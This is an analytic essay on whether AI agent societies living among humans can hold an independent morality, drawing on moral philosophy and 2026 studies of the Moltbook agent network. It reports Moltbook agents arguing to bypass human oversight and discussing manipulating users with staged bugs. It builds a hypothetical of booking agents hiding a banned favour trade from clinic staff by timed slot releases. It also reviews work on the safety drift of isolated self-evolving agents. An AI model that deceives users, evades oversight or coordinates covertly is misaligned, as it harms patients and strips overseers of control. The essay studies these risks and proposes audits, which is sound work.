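The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth does not follow from them. A description can fit many agents and still be about one of them. Suppose the clinic's log records that the releasing agent gave the slot to the patient with pneumonia. Many agents could have done the same, but the entry is about what this agent did. An agent that blames the releasing agent on that basis makes no claim about the others.

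The fifth step relies on an ambiguity in the word "class". If the class contains every agent that matches the judge's observations, and those observations are correct, then the individual fits it automatically and the judge attributes nothing extra to that individual. Prejudice requires a class with further features, such as "agents from community B", whose members supposedly exaggerate. Costa's own definition of prejudice as a substitution of conducts implies that some judgments are free of it, because a judge can apply the judgment rules to what the agent actually did.

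Blind judgment is another counterexample. Robin Hood knows nothing about Little John's beliefs or standards, so the program uses Robin Hood's own instead. The judgment is unfair to Little John, but it does not rely on a belief about what people like him usually do. An agent with too little information can also decline to judge, since Costa's rules permit judgments but do not require them.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Every norm applies to a class, so a judge has to classify the agent and its conduct before applying one, and classifications leave things out. A judge that considers motives has to infer them, often from what similar agents tend to want. The less it knows about the individual, the more its expectations about similar agents can influence the result. How often agents generalize about groups is an empirical question.

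### How agents on Moltbook describe humans

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, studied an archive of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The archive was exported in April 2026 and contained about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents.

They first searched for sentences that mentioned humans and used phrasing typical of generalizations, such as "humans are" or "why do humans always". They left out sentences whose only word for humans was "people", because agents on Moltbook often call each other people. This produced 17,343 sentences from 14,729 posts. The language model GPT-5.1 then read each sentence with its post and decided whether the sentence made a general claim about humans. They instructed the model to exclude one-off events from which the writer drew no general conclusion.

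That instruction distinguishes between reporting what someone did and saying what their kind is like, which Costa's argument conflates. People can make this distinction fairly consistently. Three students independently labelled 280 of the sentences and agreed about 90% of the time on whether a sentence made a general claim. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority equally often. Part of this agreement is due to chance, since most of the test sentences did make a general claim.

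GPT-5.1 found a general claim in 10,943 sentences, or 63% of those it read. A little over half of these were mainly descriptive, for example that humans have debated consciousness for millennia. The other 5,248 evaluated humans in one of four respects:

| What the sentence evaluates | Share of evaluative sentences | Negative sentences, as a share of all evaluative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 53.4% |
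| Autonomy | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| Morality | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 4.5% |

About 73% of the evaluative sentences were negative. Xu and colleagues also report that the negative share stayed at roughly 40–46% over time, but this lower figure seems to count the descriptive sentences too, most of which were neutral.

The agents' most common complaint was that humans are slow, inattentive or unable to understand things. They criticized humans on moral grounds much less often, and when they did, they often accused humans of demanding values from agents that humans do not live by themselves. Costa's moral model has no obvious place for the complaints about competence, since being slow breaks no moral norm. Such complaints can still influence how agents treat human supervision. In a small set of posts that Xu and colleagues picked out as relevant to safety, some agents described human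 oversight as too unreliable and argued for building systems that bypass it. Others discussed manipulating their users with staged bugs or false status signals.

Xu and colleagues found some signs that hostile language spreads. Of 36 posts that used a dehumanizing label such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had comments that repeated the label or a variant. Five of those commenters had never used such a label before. With so few cases and no experiment, this does not establish that the posts caused commenters to use the labels.

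Xu and colleagues also looked for bias between agents by checking whether outsiders' posts in a community received less attention. At first, outsiders' posts seemed to receive more comments, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers compared each author's posts with that author's own average. They therefore found little evidence of a consistent bias either way. But the number of comments is a crude measure, because agents can comment to praise a post or to attack it.

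The search selected candidate sentences that looked like generalizations, and these came from about 1.4% of all posts, so the results do not show that agents spend much of their time disparaging humans. The ten most active authors wrote only about 14% of the general claims, so a few prolific accounts do not explain the pattern. Some of the hostile posts may have been role play.

In Costa's terms, the study found agents assigning an identity to humans as a group. An agent would be prejudiced only if it judged a particular person by that identity, for instance by ignoring a doctor's correction because humans supposedly make mistakes. Xu and colleagues did not test for this, but they warn that agents may generalize in the other direction, from experience with one user to claims about all humans. They also did not systematically compare what agents write about humans with what agents write about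 each other, so their figures cannot show whether agents are harsher about humans.

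## The argument that an agent society among humans cannot have an independent morality

The clinic's patients judge the booking agents too, and they can act on their judgments. Points of view like theirs are the subject of Costa's claim about embedded societies, which he makes in three sentences and a diagram:

- An agent society that stands alone can develop its epistemic structure and its moral system "in ways that are uncompromised by external conditions".
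- When an agent society is embedded among humans, both "necessarily have to take into account" the epistemic and moral points of view of those humans and their groups.
- When it also acts as an intermediary between human groups, its agents have to allow for the possibility that those groups externalize their points of view.

Costa claims that an embedded society must take into account the moral views of the people around it, but not that it must share them. An agent can consider a view and then reject it. He also leaves open who must consider these views. An epistemic structure is a formal description and can't consider opinions, so the requirement must fall on the agents or their designers. Costa seems to have both in mind, since by "moral design" he means building an architecture that helps the agents handle moral issues.

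Costa gives a reason for what he says about intermediaries. For embedded societies in general he offers only the word "necessarily".

### A reconstruction of the argument

The argument below is a reconstruction. Costa doesn't state it, although it uses his concepts.

```
Effects:       The agents' conduct affects humans.
Judgments:     Those humans judge the conduct by their own moral models.
Consequences:  Their judgments change what the agents can do.
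Error:         A society that ignores these judgments misjudges
               its own situation.
Conclusion:    An embedded society has to take human points of view
               into account.
```

The effects premise follows almost directly from the definition of an embedded society, and it doesn't require the agents to be morally responsible for anything. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, argues that technological artifacts are not moral agents, because they can't deliberate about right and wrong and nobody expects them to behave morally. Their effects can still be just or unjust. In Brey's example, a computer network that gives some users extra bandwidth at random is less just than one that gives everyone the same amount. Patients could likewise complain that a simple calendar program was unjust if it gave out early appointments at random.

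The judgments premise explains why Costa mentions epistemic points of view as well as moral ones. People judge what they believe happened. If a patient thinks the agents sell slots for money, she may blame them for a sale that never took place and stop using her agent. The other agents can't anticipate this unless they track what she believes, including her false beliefs.

People can act on their judgments. A patient can switch off her agent and telephone the front desk, the clinic's manager can ban the trading of favours, and a legislature can regulate it. For a similar case, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that the platform's provider can introduce allocation caps or priority queues if agents representing well-resourced users keep monopolizing appointment slots.

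Lee and colleagues count governance of this kind among the four properties that make a population of agents a society. The agents must have objectives of their own or of their users, be subject to rules that the hosting system sets, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. They think no existing system has all four. On this definition, every agent society has a host that can restrict it, so the consequences premise holds wherever people run the host and care about what the agents do.

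*Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* treats people, their organizations, the agents that represent them and the technical machinery as parts of one system. On this view, the patients are part of the system too, so a patient who tells her agent to stop trading is changing it from within.

As for the error premise, suppose the agents assume that only the calendar can prevent them from repaying favours. In January, one agent gives up a good slot for a promised one in March. Patients complain, and in February the manager bans trading. The agent made a bad deal because it had left the patients' reaction out of the states it considered possible.

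The conclusion also assumes that the society has something to lose. A group of agents with no stake in future bookings could misjudge its situation and have no reason to correct the mistake. So the "has to" in the conclusion is conditional on the agents wanting to keep working successfully among people.

### What "cannot" might mean

The claim that an embedded society cannot have an independent morality can mean four different things, and the premises don't support them equally.

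| Sense | Meaning | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Human views will influence the society's norms. | effects, judgments and consequences |
| Practical | The society can't keep its norms independent and still achieve its aims. | the same premises, if people can frustrate those aims |
| Epistemic | The society can't understand its situation while it ignores human views. | all four premises |
| Moral | The society has no right to settle its norms without regard to the people they affect. | effects, but only with an added moral premise |

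A society's morality depends causally on human views if its norms would be different if those views were different. This dependence can be slight. If complaints lead the agents to stop trading on Fridays and change nothing else, people have influenced the agents' norms, but most people would still say that the agents have a morality of their own. People also need to know what the agents are doing to influence them, so patients who would hate the trades but never learn of them put no pressure on the agents.

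The practical sense has a precursor in David Hume's *Of Justice*, which describes how rules of justice spread. A family adopts the rules it needs to live together, and these cover only its members. When several families form a society cut off from all others, the rules extend to its borders and lose their force beyond them. If separate societies then deal with each other "for mutual convenience and advantage", the boundaries of justice widen again. Costa's contrast between isolated and embedded societies resembles the last two stages. But in Hume's account the rules spread because they are useful to the parties, so an agent society that gains nothing from dealing with people would have no such reason to extend its rules to them.

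The premises best support the epistemic sense, because people's judgments are part of the environment that the agents have to understand. Some ignorance of those judgments is harmless. For example, the agents don't need to know what patients think of the 24-hour time format that the agents use in messages to one another.

The premises are not enough to establish the claim in its moral sense, because they describe what people do and what happens to agents that fail to anticipate it, but not what the agents owe to anyone.

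### What "taking into account" might require

Costa's phrase is just as flexible. For community B, which believes that the sickest patient should go first, it could require the agents to do any of the following:

- know B's view, for example by recording that B's patients hold it;
- predict B's reaction, and so expect a complaint when a patient with a sore knee gets the Thursday slot;
- answer to B, which means giving reasons for the decision, hearing objections and being ready to change the decision because of them;
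- comply with B's rule, and give the slot to the sickest patient whatever their own norms recommend;
- adopt B's rule as their own, and blame one another for breaking it.

Later items on the list are generally more demanding, but an agent can do some items without the others. For example, an agent that runs a fixed sickest-first program complies with B's rule even if it has no information about what anyone in B believes.

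The reconstructed argument supports knowing and predicting, but it supports compliance only where an agent loses more by breaking the rule than by keeping it. Suppose the manager bans trading, each forbidden trade is worth 10 points to an agent by its own measure, and the clinic penalizes the agent 50 points whenever the staff notice one. The agent loses on average only if the staff notice more than one trade in five. Below that rate, the argument gives it no reason to comply.

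The argument's support for making agents answerable to people is similarly conditional. If patients abandon agents that never explain themselves, the agents have a practical reason to offer explanations, but soothing false explanations might keep patients equally well.

An agent can also know people's moral views and predict their reactions while treating them badly. A good swindler knows what his victims consider fair and uses that knowledge to gain their trust. Xu and colleagues found posts on Moltbook in which agents discussed manipulating their users with staged bugs, which also requires predicting how people will react. Costa's claim therefore can't protect the patients without a premise about what the agents, or the people responsible for them, owe those patients.

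### Strawson on resentment

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* is one possible source of that premise. It stresses how much people care about the attitudes others show towards them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and similar responses "reactive attitudes". They rest on a demand that others show us some goodwill or regard. Moral indignation rests on the same demand, made on behalf of other people.

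Strawson contrasts these responses with what he calls the objective attitude, which people often take towards someone they consider deranged. They see him as somebody to manage, treat or take "precautionary account" of. They can talk and even negotiate with him, but they can only pretend to reason with him. Agents that merely know and predict the patients' moral views would treat the patients in much the same way.

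The reconstructed argument has a gap that Strawson found in some philosophers' accounts of blame. Those philosophers justified blame by its usefulness in regulating behaviour, and so lost sight of the attitudes it expresses. In the four premises, blame similarly matters as a hazard that might get trading banned. But the patient who asked first on Monday and lost the slot to a favour is also demanding some regard, and the agents wouldn't meet that demand by predicting the complaint more accurately.

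Patients may not make this demand of software. Strawson distinguishes two kinds of plea on behalf of someone who has caused harm. "He didn't know" removes resentment about a particular injury but leaves the person fully responsible in general. "He's only a child" suggests that the usual demand doesn't apply to him, or not fully. Patients might accept the first kind of plea when a wrong severity score misled an agent. Many would go further and say that it's only a program. They would then resent the clinic or the designers, who would have to answer for the agents' conduct.

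There may be a middle ground between the two attitudes. Strawson says that parents treat young children with a mixture of both, which shifts as the children become capable of moral relationships. People could come to treat some agents similarly, although agents may not develop as children do.

Strawson explains why people want answers from those who affect them, but he doesn't prove that they are entitled to answers from an agent society. He thinks the whole framework of reactive attitudes neither needs nor permits a justification from outside, yet an agent society without such attitudes could ask for one. The demand for regard that he describes also supports answering to community B more than complying with B's rule or adopting it, because one can show regard for people while thinking their rule is wrong.

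### Baier on the moral point of view

The philosopher Kurt Baier offered a standard meant to justify moral rules. According to *Moral Point of View Theories* (Nielsen, 1999), Baier held that we take the moral point of view when we regard a group's rules as designed for people who are all equally important "centres" of needs, desires and aims. This is the point of view of an impartial, dispassionate observer. By this standard, a moral conviction is justified if everyone who honestly took this point of view, reasoned clearly and knew the relevant facts would agree with it.

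Baier also set conditions on the rules themselves. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baier, Kurt (1917–)*, a moral rule must be teachable to everybody, so it can't depend on concepts that ordinary adults lack, and it must not become pointless once everybody has learned it. These conditions are formal, but Baier also required the content of moral rules to be for the good of everyone alike.

The agents' practice of returning favours easily meets the formal conditions, since any adult can understand it. It is less clear whether the practice is for the good of everyone alike. Trading fills gaps in the calendar, so more patients are seen. But a patient who has just registered has an agent with no favours to call in, and a patient with a serious chronic illness can rarely give up an appointment, so her agent can rarely earn any. The practice works worst for some of the people who most need appointments,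 and an impartial observer would probably demand changes, such as a rule that urgent cases take priority over favours owed.

If Baier's standard is the moral premise, the agents or their designers must be able to justify the society's norms to everyone they affect. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), leads to a similar requirement. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The chronically ill patient has good reason to reject a principle that lets favours decide who waits.

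Baier asks what people would agree to if they were impartial and well informed, and Scanlon asks what they could reasonably reject, so neither standard makes people's actual opinions binding. If some patients thought that foreigners should always wait longest, the agents should ignore that opinion under either standard. The premise therefore supports making the agents answerable to the patients, but it can also count against doing what the patients want.

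An argument that the agents should comply needs a different premise, about authority. If a patient tells her agent not to trade her appointments, it should obey because it acts for her, but her authority doesn't extend to an exchange between two other agents. The clinic has wider authority because it owns the calendar and is responsible for the care. Whether the agents should also adopt a community's view is a separate question, which depends on whether the view is right or human judgment on the matter deserves deference.

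Critics have two main objections to Baier. Some, including J. L. Mackie, say that he describes the moral point of view of modern liberal societies and presents it as the only one. The second objection is that, on his account, the codes of slave and caste societies would not count as moralities at all, even mistaken ones. Nielsen reports that this seems to reduce the account to absurdity. The reference entry *Moral Point of View* describes an alternative: identify moral points of view by purely descriptive or formal features and leave open which of them are good.

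The choice between these definitions affects the whole claim. If a morality must by definition give everyone's good equal weight, then a system of norms that disregards the patients is not a morality, and an embedded society trivially cannot have an independent one. But this conclusion would concern only the word "morality", because the agents could keep following the same norms. Under a descriptive definition, their system can be a morality and still be a bad one. Costa's definition is descriptive, because it sets no condition on the content of the norms.

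The other objection is that someone can understand the moral point of view and still decline to take it. Baier thought he could show that reason requires people to be moral. Nielsen and the philosopher William Frankena disagreed, and argued that a free rider who is reasonably safe need not be irrational. Nielsen does find it plausible, as Baier argues, that a society should have a morality because everyone is better off when people accept rules that override self-interest. This gives the clinic a good reason to want moral agents, but it doesn't show that a society of agents without moral commitments would be making a mistake in reasoning.

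### Four hard cases

Religious minorities often keep their own morality inside a larger society. Members of a small Sabbath-keeping community may refuse to trade on Saturdays in a city where everyone else shops. They know their neighbours see nothing wrong with Saturday trading, they obey the city's laws, and they can explain their refusal if asked. They have not adopted the majority's view, and nobody needs them to adopt it.

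This case refutes any version of the claim that requires an embedded society to adopt the morality around it. It is compatible with Costa's wording, since the community does take its neighbours' views into account. The community is also most independent where its rules apply to its own members. If it tried to close its neighbours' shops, they would rightly want a say. Likewise, the agents can settle the etiquette of their messages among themselves, but their favours also affect patients, by determining which of them wait.

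The case for tolerating religious minorities applies less strongly to artificial agents. One reason to tolerate these minorities is that people suffer when others force them to act against their conscience, and nobody has established that booking agents would be harmed in a comparable way.

A society might also comply outwardly while keeping other norms in private. During the English civil wars, certain religious sects held that only the saints had a right to rule and to own property. Hume thought it probable that public horror soon forced these sects "to renounce, or at least conceal their tenets". An observer who sees only behaviour may not be able to tell whether a society has given up its norms or hidden them.

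Agents at the clinic could easily hide their favours. Suppose the manager bans favours and the agents stop recording them. An agent that owes a favour could release a slot to the calendar at a prearranged second, and its partner could book it immediately. The calendar would look the same as it would after an innocent cancellation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes social norms, which people expect others to enforce, from moral rules, which people follow out of inner conviction whatever others do. These agents treat the manager's ban as a social norm at most.

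The agents have still taken human views into account in the weak sense, since they know about the ban, predict what the staff will check, and have changed their conduct accordingly. Their morality isn't causally independent either, because they hide the favours only because people object. But they don't answer to the patients, who can't challenge a practice they don't know exists. Checking agents one at a time could miss the arrangement, because each release and each booking looks normal. Lee and colleagues suggest that platforms develop audits of whole groups to detect agents coordinating to get around a safety filter. The same approach could reveal pairs of agents that pass slots to each other suspiciously often.

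The reconstruction is harder to defend for a society too powerful to fear sanctions. If patients have no other way to get an appointment and the clinic can't switch the agents off, the consequences premise fails, and the practical argument fails with it. The epistemic argument also becomes much weaker, because an error about human opinion no longer harms the agents.

Hume imagines a similar imbalance in which humans are the stronger party, living among rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He concludes that we would be required to treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property against our will. Our dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality". As Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment*, these creatures can obey, give up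 possessions and resent their position, but they have no part in making the conventions that create rights. If Hume is right, humans living beside a sufficiently powerful agent society could hope only for kindness from it.

Hume's own examples make his conclusion hard to accept. He writes that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation to the Indians, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Most readers today would say that the victims were owed justice no matter how little they could do to enforce it. Kurt Baier's standard implies this, because it counts a person's needs equally whether or not she can retaliate. Strawson's account at least allows it, because someone powerless can resent being ignored as much as anyone else.

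For a powerful agent society, then, the claim that it cannot have an independent morality depends entirely on the added moral premise. That premise may be true and still not motivate the agents, as Frankena and Nielsen's safe free rider illustrates. A designer who wants such a society to be accountable to people would need to build in that commitment while people can still correct the agents.

Finally, language-model agents learned much of their morality from human text, so in one sense it was never independent. This is a bigger problem for Costa's claim about isolated societies than for his claim about embedded ones. Even if an isolated society receives no correction from humans, the human ideas it starts with are an external condition on its development. How its standards change after that is an empirical question.

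Even if an embedded society's morals have human origins, the agents may still need to consult the people around them. The text they learned from came from millions of writers, few of whom have ever been patients at this clinic, and someone who learned her morals from her parents can still wrong her neighbours. The group's norms may also differ from what each agent learned. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of interacting agents developed strong collective biases even though the individual agents were unbiased, and conclude that aligning agents in isolation doesn't guarantee an aligned population.

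### Societies that mediate between human groups

Costa also makes a claim about agent societies that, like the clinic's, stand between groups that disagree. The clinic's agents must allow that communities A and B may externalize, each treating its own view as the objective one, because moral contradictions between the communities become objective only if they do.

Groups can fight over a slot without externalizing anything. Even if A and B each said only "this is our rule", the clinic would still have one Thursday appointment and two incompatible requests for it. When the groups externalize their rules, they dispute who is right as well as who gets the appointment.

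There is good reason to expect people to externalize their moral views. In Strawson's account, moral indignation expresses a demand for regard on behalf of everyone, which is hard to reconcile with thinking one is merely reporting a local custom. Kurt Baier's moral point of view is that of an impartial observer, and members of both communities may sincerely believe they have taken it. A treats patients equally by considering only the order of requests, and B does so by giving the same weight to the same degree of suffering. People who externalize a moral view are therefore not necessarily arrogant, and may just be doing what they think morality requires.

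An agent that doesn't expect this will misread complaints. Suppose a patient from community A says that the agents wronged her by letting someone jump the queue, and her agent replies that they did break A's rule. The reply is accurate but doesn't address her complaint that the agents acted wrongly. But if the agents externalized too, and announced that returning favours is objectively fair, they would become a third party to the dispute they are supposed to mediate.

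The difference also affects which compromises can work. If each community wants its rule only for its own patients, the clinic could divide the appointments between two calendars, one run by order of request and the other by severity. But if B holds that it is wrong to make any very ill person wait, it will object to A's calendar the first time a patient from A with pneumonia has to wait behind one with a rash. To anticipate that objection, the agents would need to know both B's rule and that B considers it correct for everyone.

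## What happens to an agent society's standards without human correction

An isolated society of language-model agents starts with moral ideas from human text, but no human corrects it afterwards. Suppose the clinic's staff stop reading complaints and changing the rules, while the booking agents go on learning from their own messages. A year later, the agents might still put a patient with pneumonia ahead of one with a rash, or they might decide only by who owes whom a favour.

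Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that some drift of this kind is unavoidable. They claim that no agent society can have all of these properties at once:

- continuous self-evolution: the agents keep learning from their interactions with one another;
- complete isolation: no person labels their data or intervenes;
- safety invariance: the society stays aligned with human values throughout.

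They call this the self-evolution trilemma, and support it with a mathematical model, an experiment and examples from Moltbook.

### The mathematical model

Wang and colleagues represent human standards as a reference distribution, π*, over every text the agents could produce. It gives each text the probability it ought to have by those standards. Nobody could write π* down, so they use it only for comparison. They assume that it puts almost all its probability on a set of acceptable texts.

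The society develops in rounds. In each round, the agents draw a fixed-size sample from the texts they produce, and they may filter those texts by their own criteria. Each agent then adjusts itself to make the texts in the sample as probable as possible.

The isolation condition says that human standards have no influence on a round except through the state the agents are already in:

```
P(next state | current state, π*) = P(next state | current state)
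```

Human standards shaped the agents' original training, so their initial state contains information about π*. A standard result called the data processing inequality limits what can happen to that information afterwards. Processing data can't add information about where the data came from, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a detail that the first copy lost. For the agents, this means

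```
I(π*; next state) ≤ I(π*; current state)
```

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one could learn about human standards by examining the agents.

Finite samples are one way to lose information. Suppose a booking agent asks whether the patient needs an interpreter in one message out of 1,000, and the agents learn from a sample of 1,000 messages. On average the sample contains one such question, but the probability that it contains none is

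```
(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37
```

An output type with probability x is missing from N independent samples with probability (1 − x)^N, which is at most e^(−Nx). If the interpreter question is missing from the sample, nothing there directly encourages the agents to keep asking it.

Wang and colleagues measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the society's output probabilities match π*, and it grows as the society gives less probability to texts that π* favours. If human standards put a share h of their weight on acceptable outputs and the society puts a share s there, then

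```
divergence ≥ h ln(h/s) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − s))
```

With h at 99%, the bound gives these values in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms:

| Society's weight on acceptable outputs | Minimum divergence |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 90% | about 0.07 nats |
| 50% | about 0.64 nats |

The main theorem combines these pieces. Once an acceptable type of output is so rare that samples often miss it, its probability tends to shrink further. Wang and colleagues argue that the divergence grows whether the lost probability goes to unacceptable outputs or to other acceptable ones.

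### Does isolation force a decline?

The data processing inequality rules out a gain in information but doesn't require a loss, because its two sides can be equal. If the clinic's agents keep an unaltered copy of their original rules, they lose no information about those rules, however much else they learn. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest periodically comparing the agents with their original model and resetting them if they have drifted too far. A society could automate that comparison without new human input. Wang and colleagues could reply that an agent that keeps resetting is no longer evolving continuously, but such an agent could keep learning about everything the resets don't affect.

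The agents' conduct can also move closer to human standards without the agents learning anything new about those standards. Suppose they know that they should check the severity scores, but skip the check in one booking out of ten. If they removed those bookings from the sample before learning from it, they would skip the check less often. The model allows this because it lets agents filter their outputs by their own criteria.

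The decay is partly an assumption. Wang and colleagues assume that if neither an output type nor anything similar appears in the sample, its expected probability falls by a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. That is plausible for a model that retrains on its own text, but it already contains much of what the theorem is supposed to show. The theorem also starts from a stage where some acceptable outputs are already rare, and it does not show that every society reaches that stage.

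The same reasoning applies to bad conduct. If the agents insult patients even less often than they ask about interpreters, the insults will be missing from samples more often, and retraining will tend to remove them too. The mathematics does not imply that good conduct is rarer than bad. In their corollary, Wang and colleagues claim only that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, which is more cautious than their headline claim.

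Under their measure, a loss of variety also counts as a loss of safety. Suppose people consider two polite ways of refusing a request equally good, and no other output is acceptable. A society that uses one of them 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.51 nats, even if 99% of its outputs are still acceptable. That is about seven times the minimum divergence for a society whose share of unacceptable outputs has risen from 1% to 10%.

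Using a single π* also simplifies the clinic case, since communities A and B would give different probabilities to "the slot goes to whoever asked first". If the agents came to hold a better standard than the people around them, the improvement would appear as drift in the divergence.

The inequality does imply that isolated agents can't find out that human standards have changed. If community A decides in June that pregnant patients may skip the queue, the agents can't learn of the decision, however well they have preserved A's old rule.

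### Can the agents check their own work?

Agents could also try to prevent drift by reviewing one another's conclusions before acting on them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this kind of review in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*. They study agents that write lessons into a shared memory, with a gate that accepts or rejects each lesson. A self-contained gate uses only the text the agents generate, while a grounded gate also uses a signal that depends on the environment, such as a test result.

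The proof uses two environments that produce the same text, but the same lessons have opposite effects in each. For example, agents in two clinics might write identical messages. In both clinics, half of the proposed lessons recommend raising older patients' severity scores and half recommend lowering them. Raising the scores is right in clinic 1 and wrong in clinic 2. In this example, the agents' error starts at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A right lesson halves the error, and a wrong one halves the gap between the error and 1.

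| Gate | Error in clinic 1 | Error in clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| rejects every lesson | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| accepts one lesson to raise the scores, then stops | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| accepts every lesson | approaches 0.5 on average | approaches 0.5 on average |
| grounded, accepts only right lessons | about 0.01 after ten rounds, on average | about 0.01 after ten rounds, on average |

Chen and colleagues prove that, for every self-contained gate, the expected error in at least one of the two environments is no lower than at the start. This holds however well the gate can analyse text, because the texts are identical in both environments. The agents with inaccurate severity scores in the earlier example had the same problem. A doctor who examined the patients could tell the two clinics apart.

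The theorem is explicitly limited to environments that text can't distinguish. Self-evaluation remains useful when the text is enough to establish correctness, as with a fully checkable proof. The theorem also doesn't imply a decline, because agents that reject every lesson stay where they began. It therefore supports a weaker claim than the trilemma, namely that agents that consult only their own text can't reliably improve on questions whose answers depend on the world outside it.

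The outside signal doesn't have to come from a person. Chen and colleagues' experiments use games and software repair, where a program can check the result, and a thermometer could correct an agent's belief about a fever. But to learn whether patients think the trading of favours is fair, the agents need a signal that depends on what patients think. If reasoning alone could settle some moral questions, the theorem would not apply to those questions.

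### The experiment, and a missing comparison

Wang and colleagues ran two kinds of self-evolving system for 20 rounds each, both built from agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another answered them, and both improved through reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In the second, an agent discussed a topic with all the others in each round, and the system stored a summary in memory.

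After each round, the researchers measured how harmfully the agents responded to 50 dangerous requests under a standard attack, and how truthfully they answered 817 questions on subjects such as health and law. Under reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and truthfulness fell. In the memory-based system, resistance to the attack weakened more slowly, but truthfulness fell more steeply.

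These results agree with the prediction, but the agents were already doing badly at the start, scoring 3.6 out of 5. The procedures also differ from the one in the theorem, where agents fit themselves to samples of their own text. Most importantly, Wang and colleagues describe no comparison group in which people corrected the agents between rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of isolation from that of further learning.

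In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on posts by AI agents on Moltbook, and its accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. As a control, they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from Reddit, a forum for people, and accuracy fell to about 21%. The Reddit text didn't correct anything the model had said, so the comparison doesn't refute Wang and colleagues. It does show that truthfulness can fall after retraining for reasons that have little to do with a lack of human input.

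The tests also cover only a small part of a moral system. The agents could refuse every dangerous request and answer every factual question correctly, yet no longer think it matters whether the sickest patient is treated first.

### Was Moltbook ever isolated?

Wang and colleagues also use evidence from Moltbook, which they call a closed ecosystem. In one example, agents took up an invented religion called Crustafarianism, announced that they had joined, and wrote scriptures for it. In another, an agent proposed destroying human civilization, and the agents that replied did not correct or report it. Wang and colleagues chose these examples by hand and don't count how often agents did object to dangerous posts.

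Other researchers studied the platform more systematically. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for norms in the platform's communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether agents adapt to the society around them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared the agents' interactions with those on human networks and traced the effects of the platform's instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many came from agents acting on their own.

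| Study | Material | Norms and interaction | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, on norms | 148,000 agents, one month | recurring post patterns in 130 of 189 larger communities, but only 2.9% reciprocity | treat humans as observers |
| Li and colleagues, on socialization | a platform with over two million registered agents | average content settled quickly, but individual agents hardly adapted | treat it as absent |
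| Zerhoudi and colleagues, on function | 1.3 million posts, 40 days | 85.6% of conversations had no reply to a reply | platform instructions changed behaviour |
| Li, on timing | 227,000 posts, 14 days | 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post | 54.8% of classifiable authors posted irregularly, as if people had prompted them |

The best evidence of norms comes from complaints. In February 2026, agents flooded Moltbook with automated posts that traded a token called mbc-20. These made up 57% of all posts in the month that Feng and colleagues studied. In communities about other subjects, they found 886 posts discussing the trading, 305 of which complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the spam had never reached. These complaints resemble the informal sanctions that accompany many norms. But people also commonly complain about spam in forums, so the agents may have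 been reproducing a pattern from their training text.

Agents on Moltbook interacted only shallowly, which is evidence against the idea that they were lowering one another's standards. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured reciprocity at 3.3%, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Li, Li and Zhou found that agents' posts barely changed in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, report that agents posted more after their most popular post. But they measured the share of an agent's posts that came after that one, which would also be high if popular posts tended to come early in an agent's posting history.

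The timing study is the most informative about whether the platform was isolated from human influence. Agents on Moltbook normally woke up on a schedule, so an agent acting on its own should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which he took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which suggested human prompting, and the remaining 29.9% were ambiguous.

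A security breach then shut the platform down for 44 hours, and the agents' owners had to reconnect them by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after it reopened, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular timing and attentive owners, but it doesn't prove that a person prompted any particular post. Li also checked promotional wording and other signs of human direction, and found them unrelated to timing. An agent can also post at regular intervals while following its owner's instructions.

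Evidence for other kinds of human influence doesn't depend on these inferences. Li reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts running the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a journalistic investigation found people could post as any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that each agent regularly downloaded a checklist from the platform and carried it out. Agents changed their behaviour at once when the platform imposed strict limits, but they ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist.

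Moltbook was therefore not isolated in the sense the trilemma requires, so it can't show what happens in a society that is. Li traced six viral phenomena on Moltbook, including religious and anti-human posts, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Some of the hostile generalizations about humans that Xu and colleagues collected may also have begun without a clearly autonomous agent.

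However, humans can influence agents without correcting them. An owner who tells an agent to advertise a token, for example, gives it new information without improving its conduct. Moltbook had plenty of human input, but as far as these studies show, little of it was meant as moral guidance.

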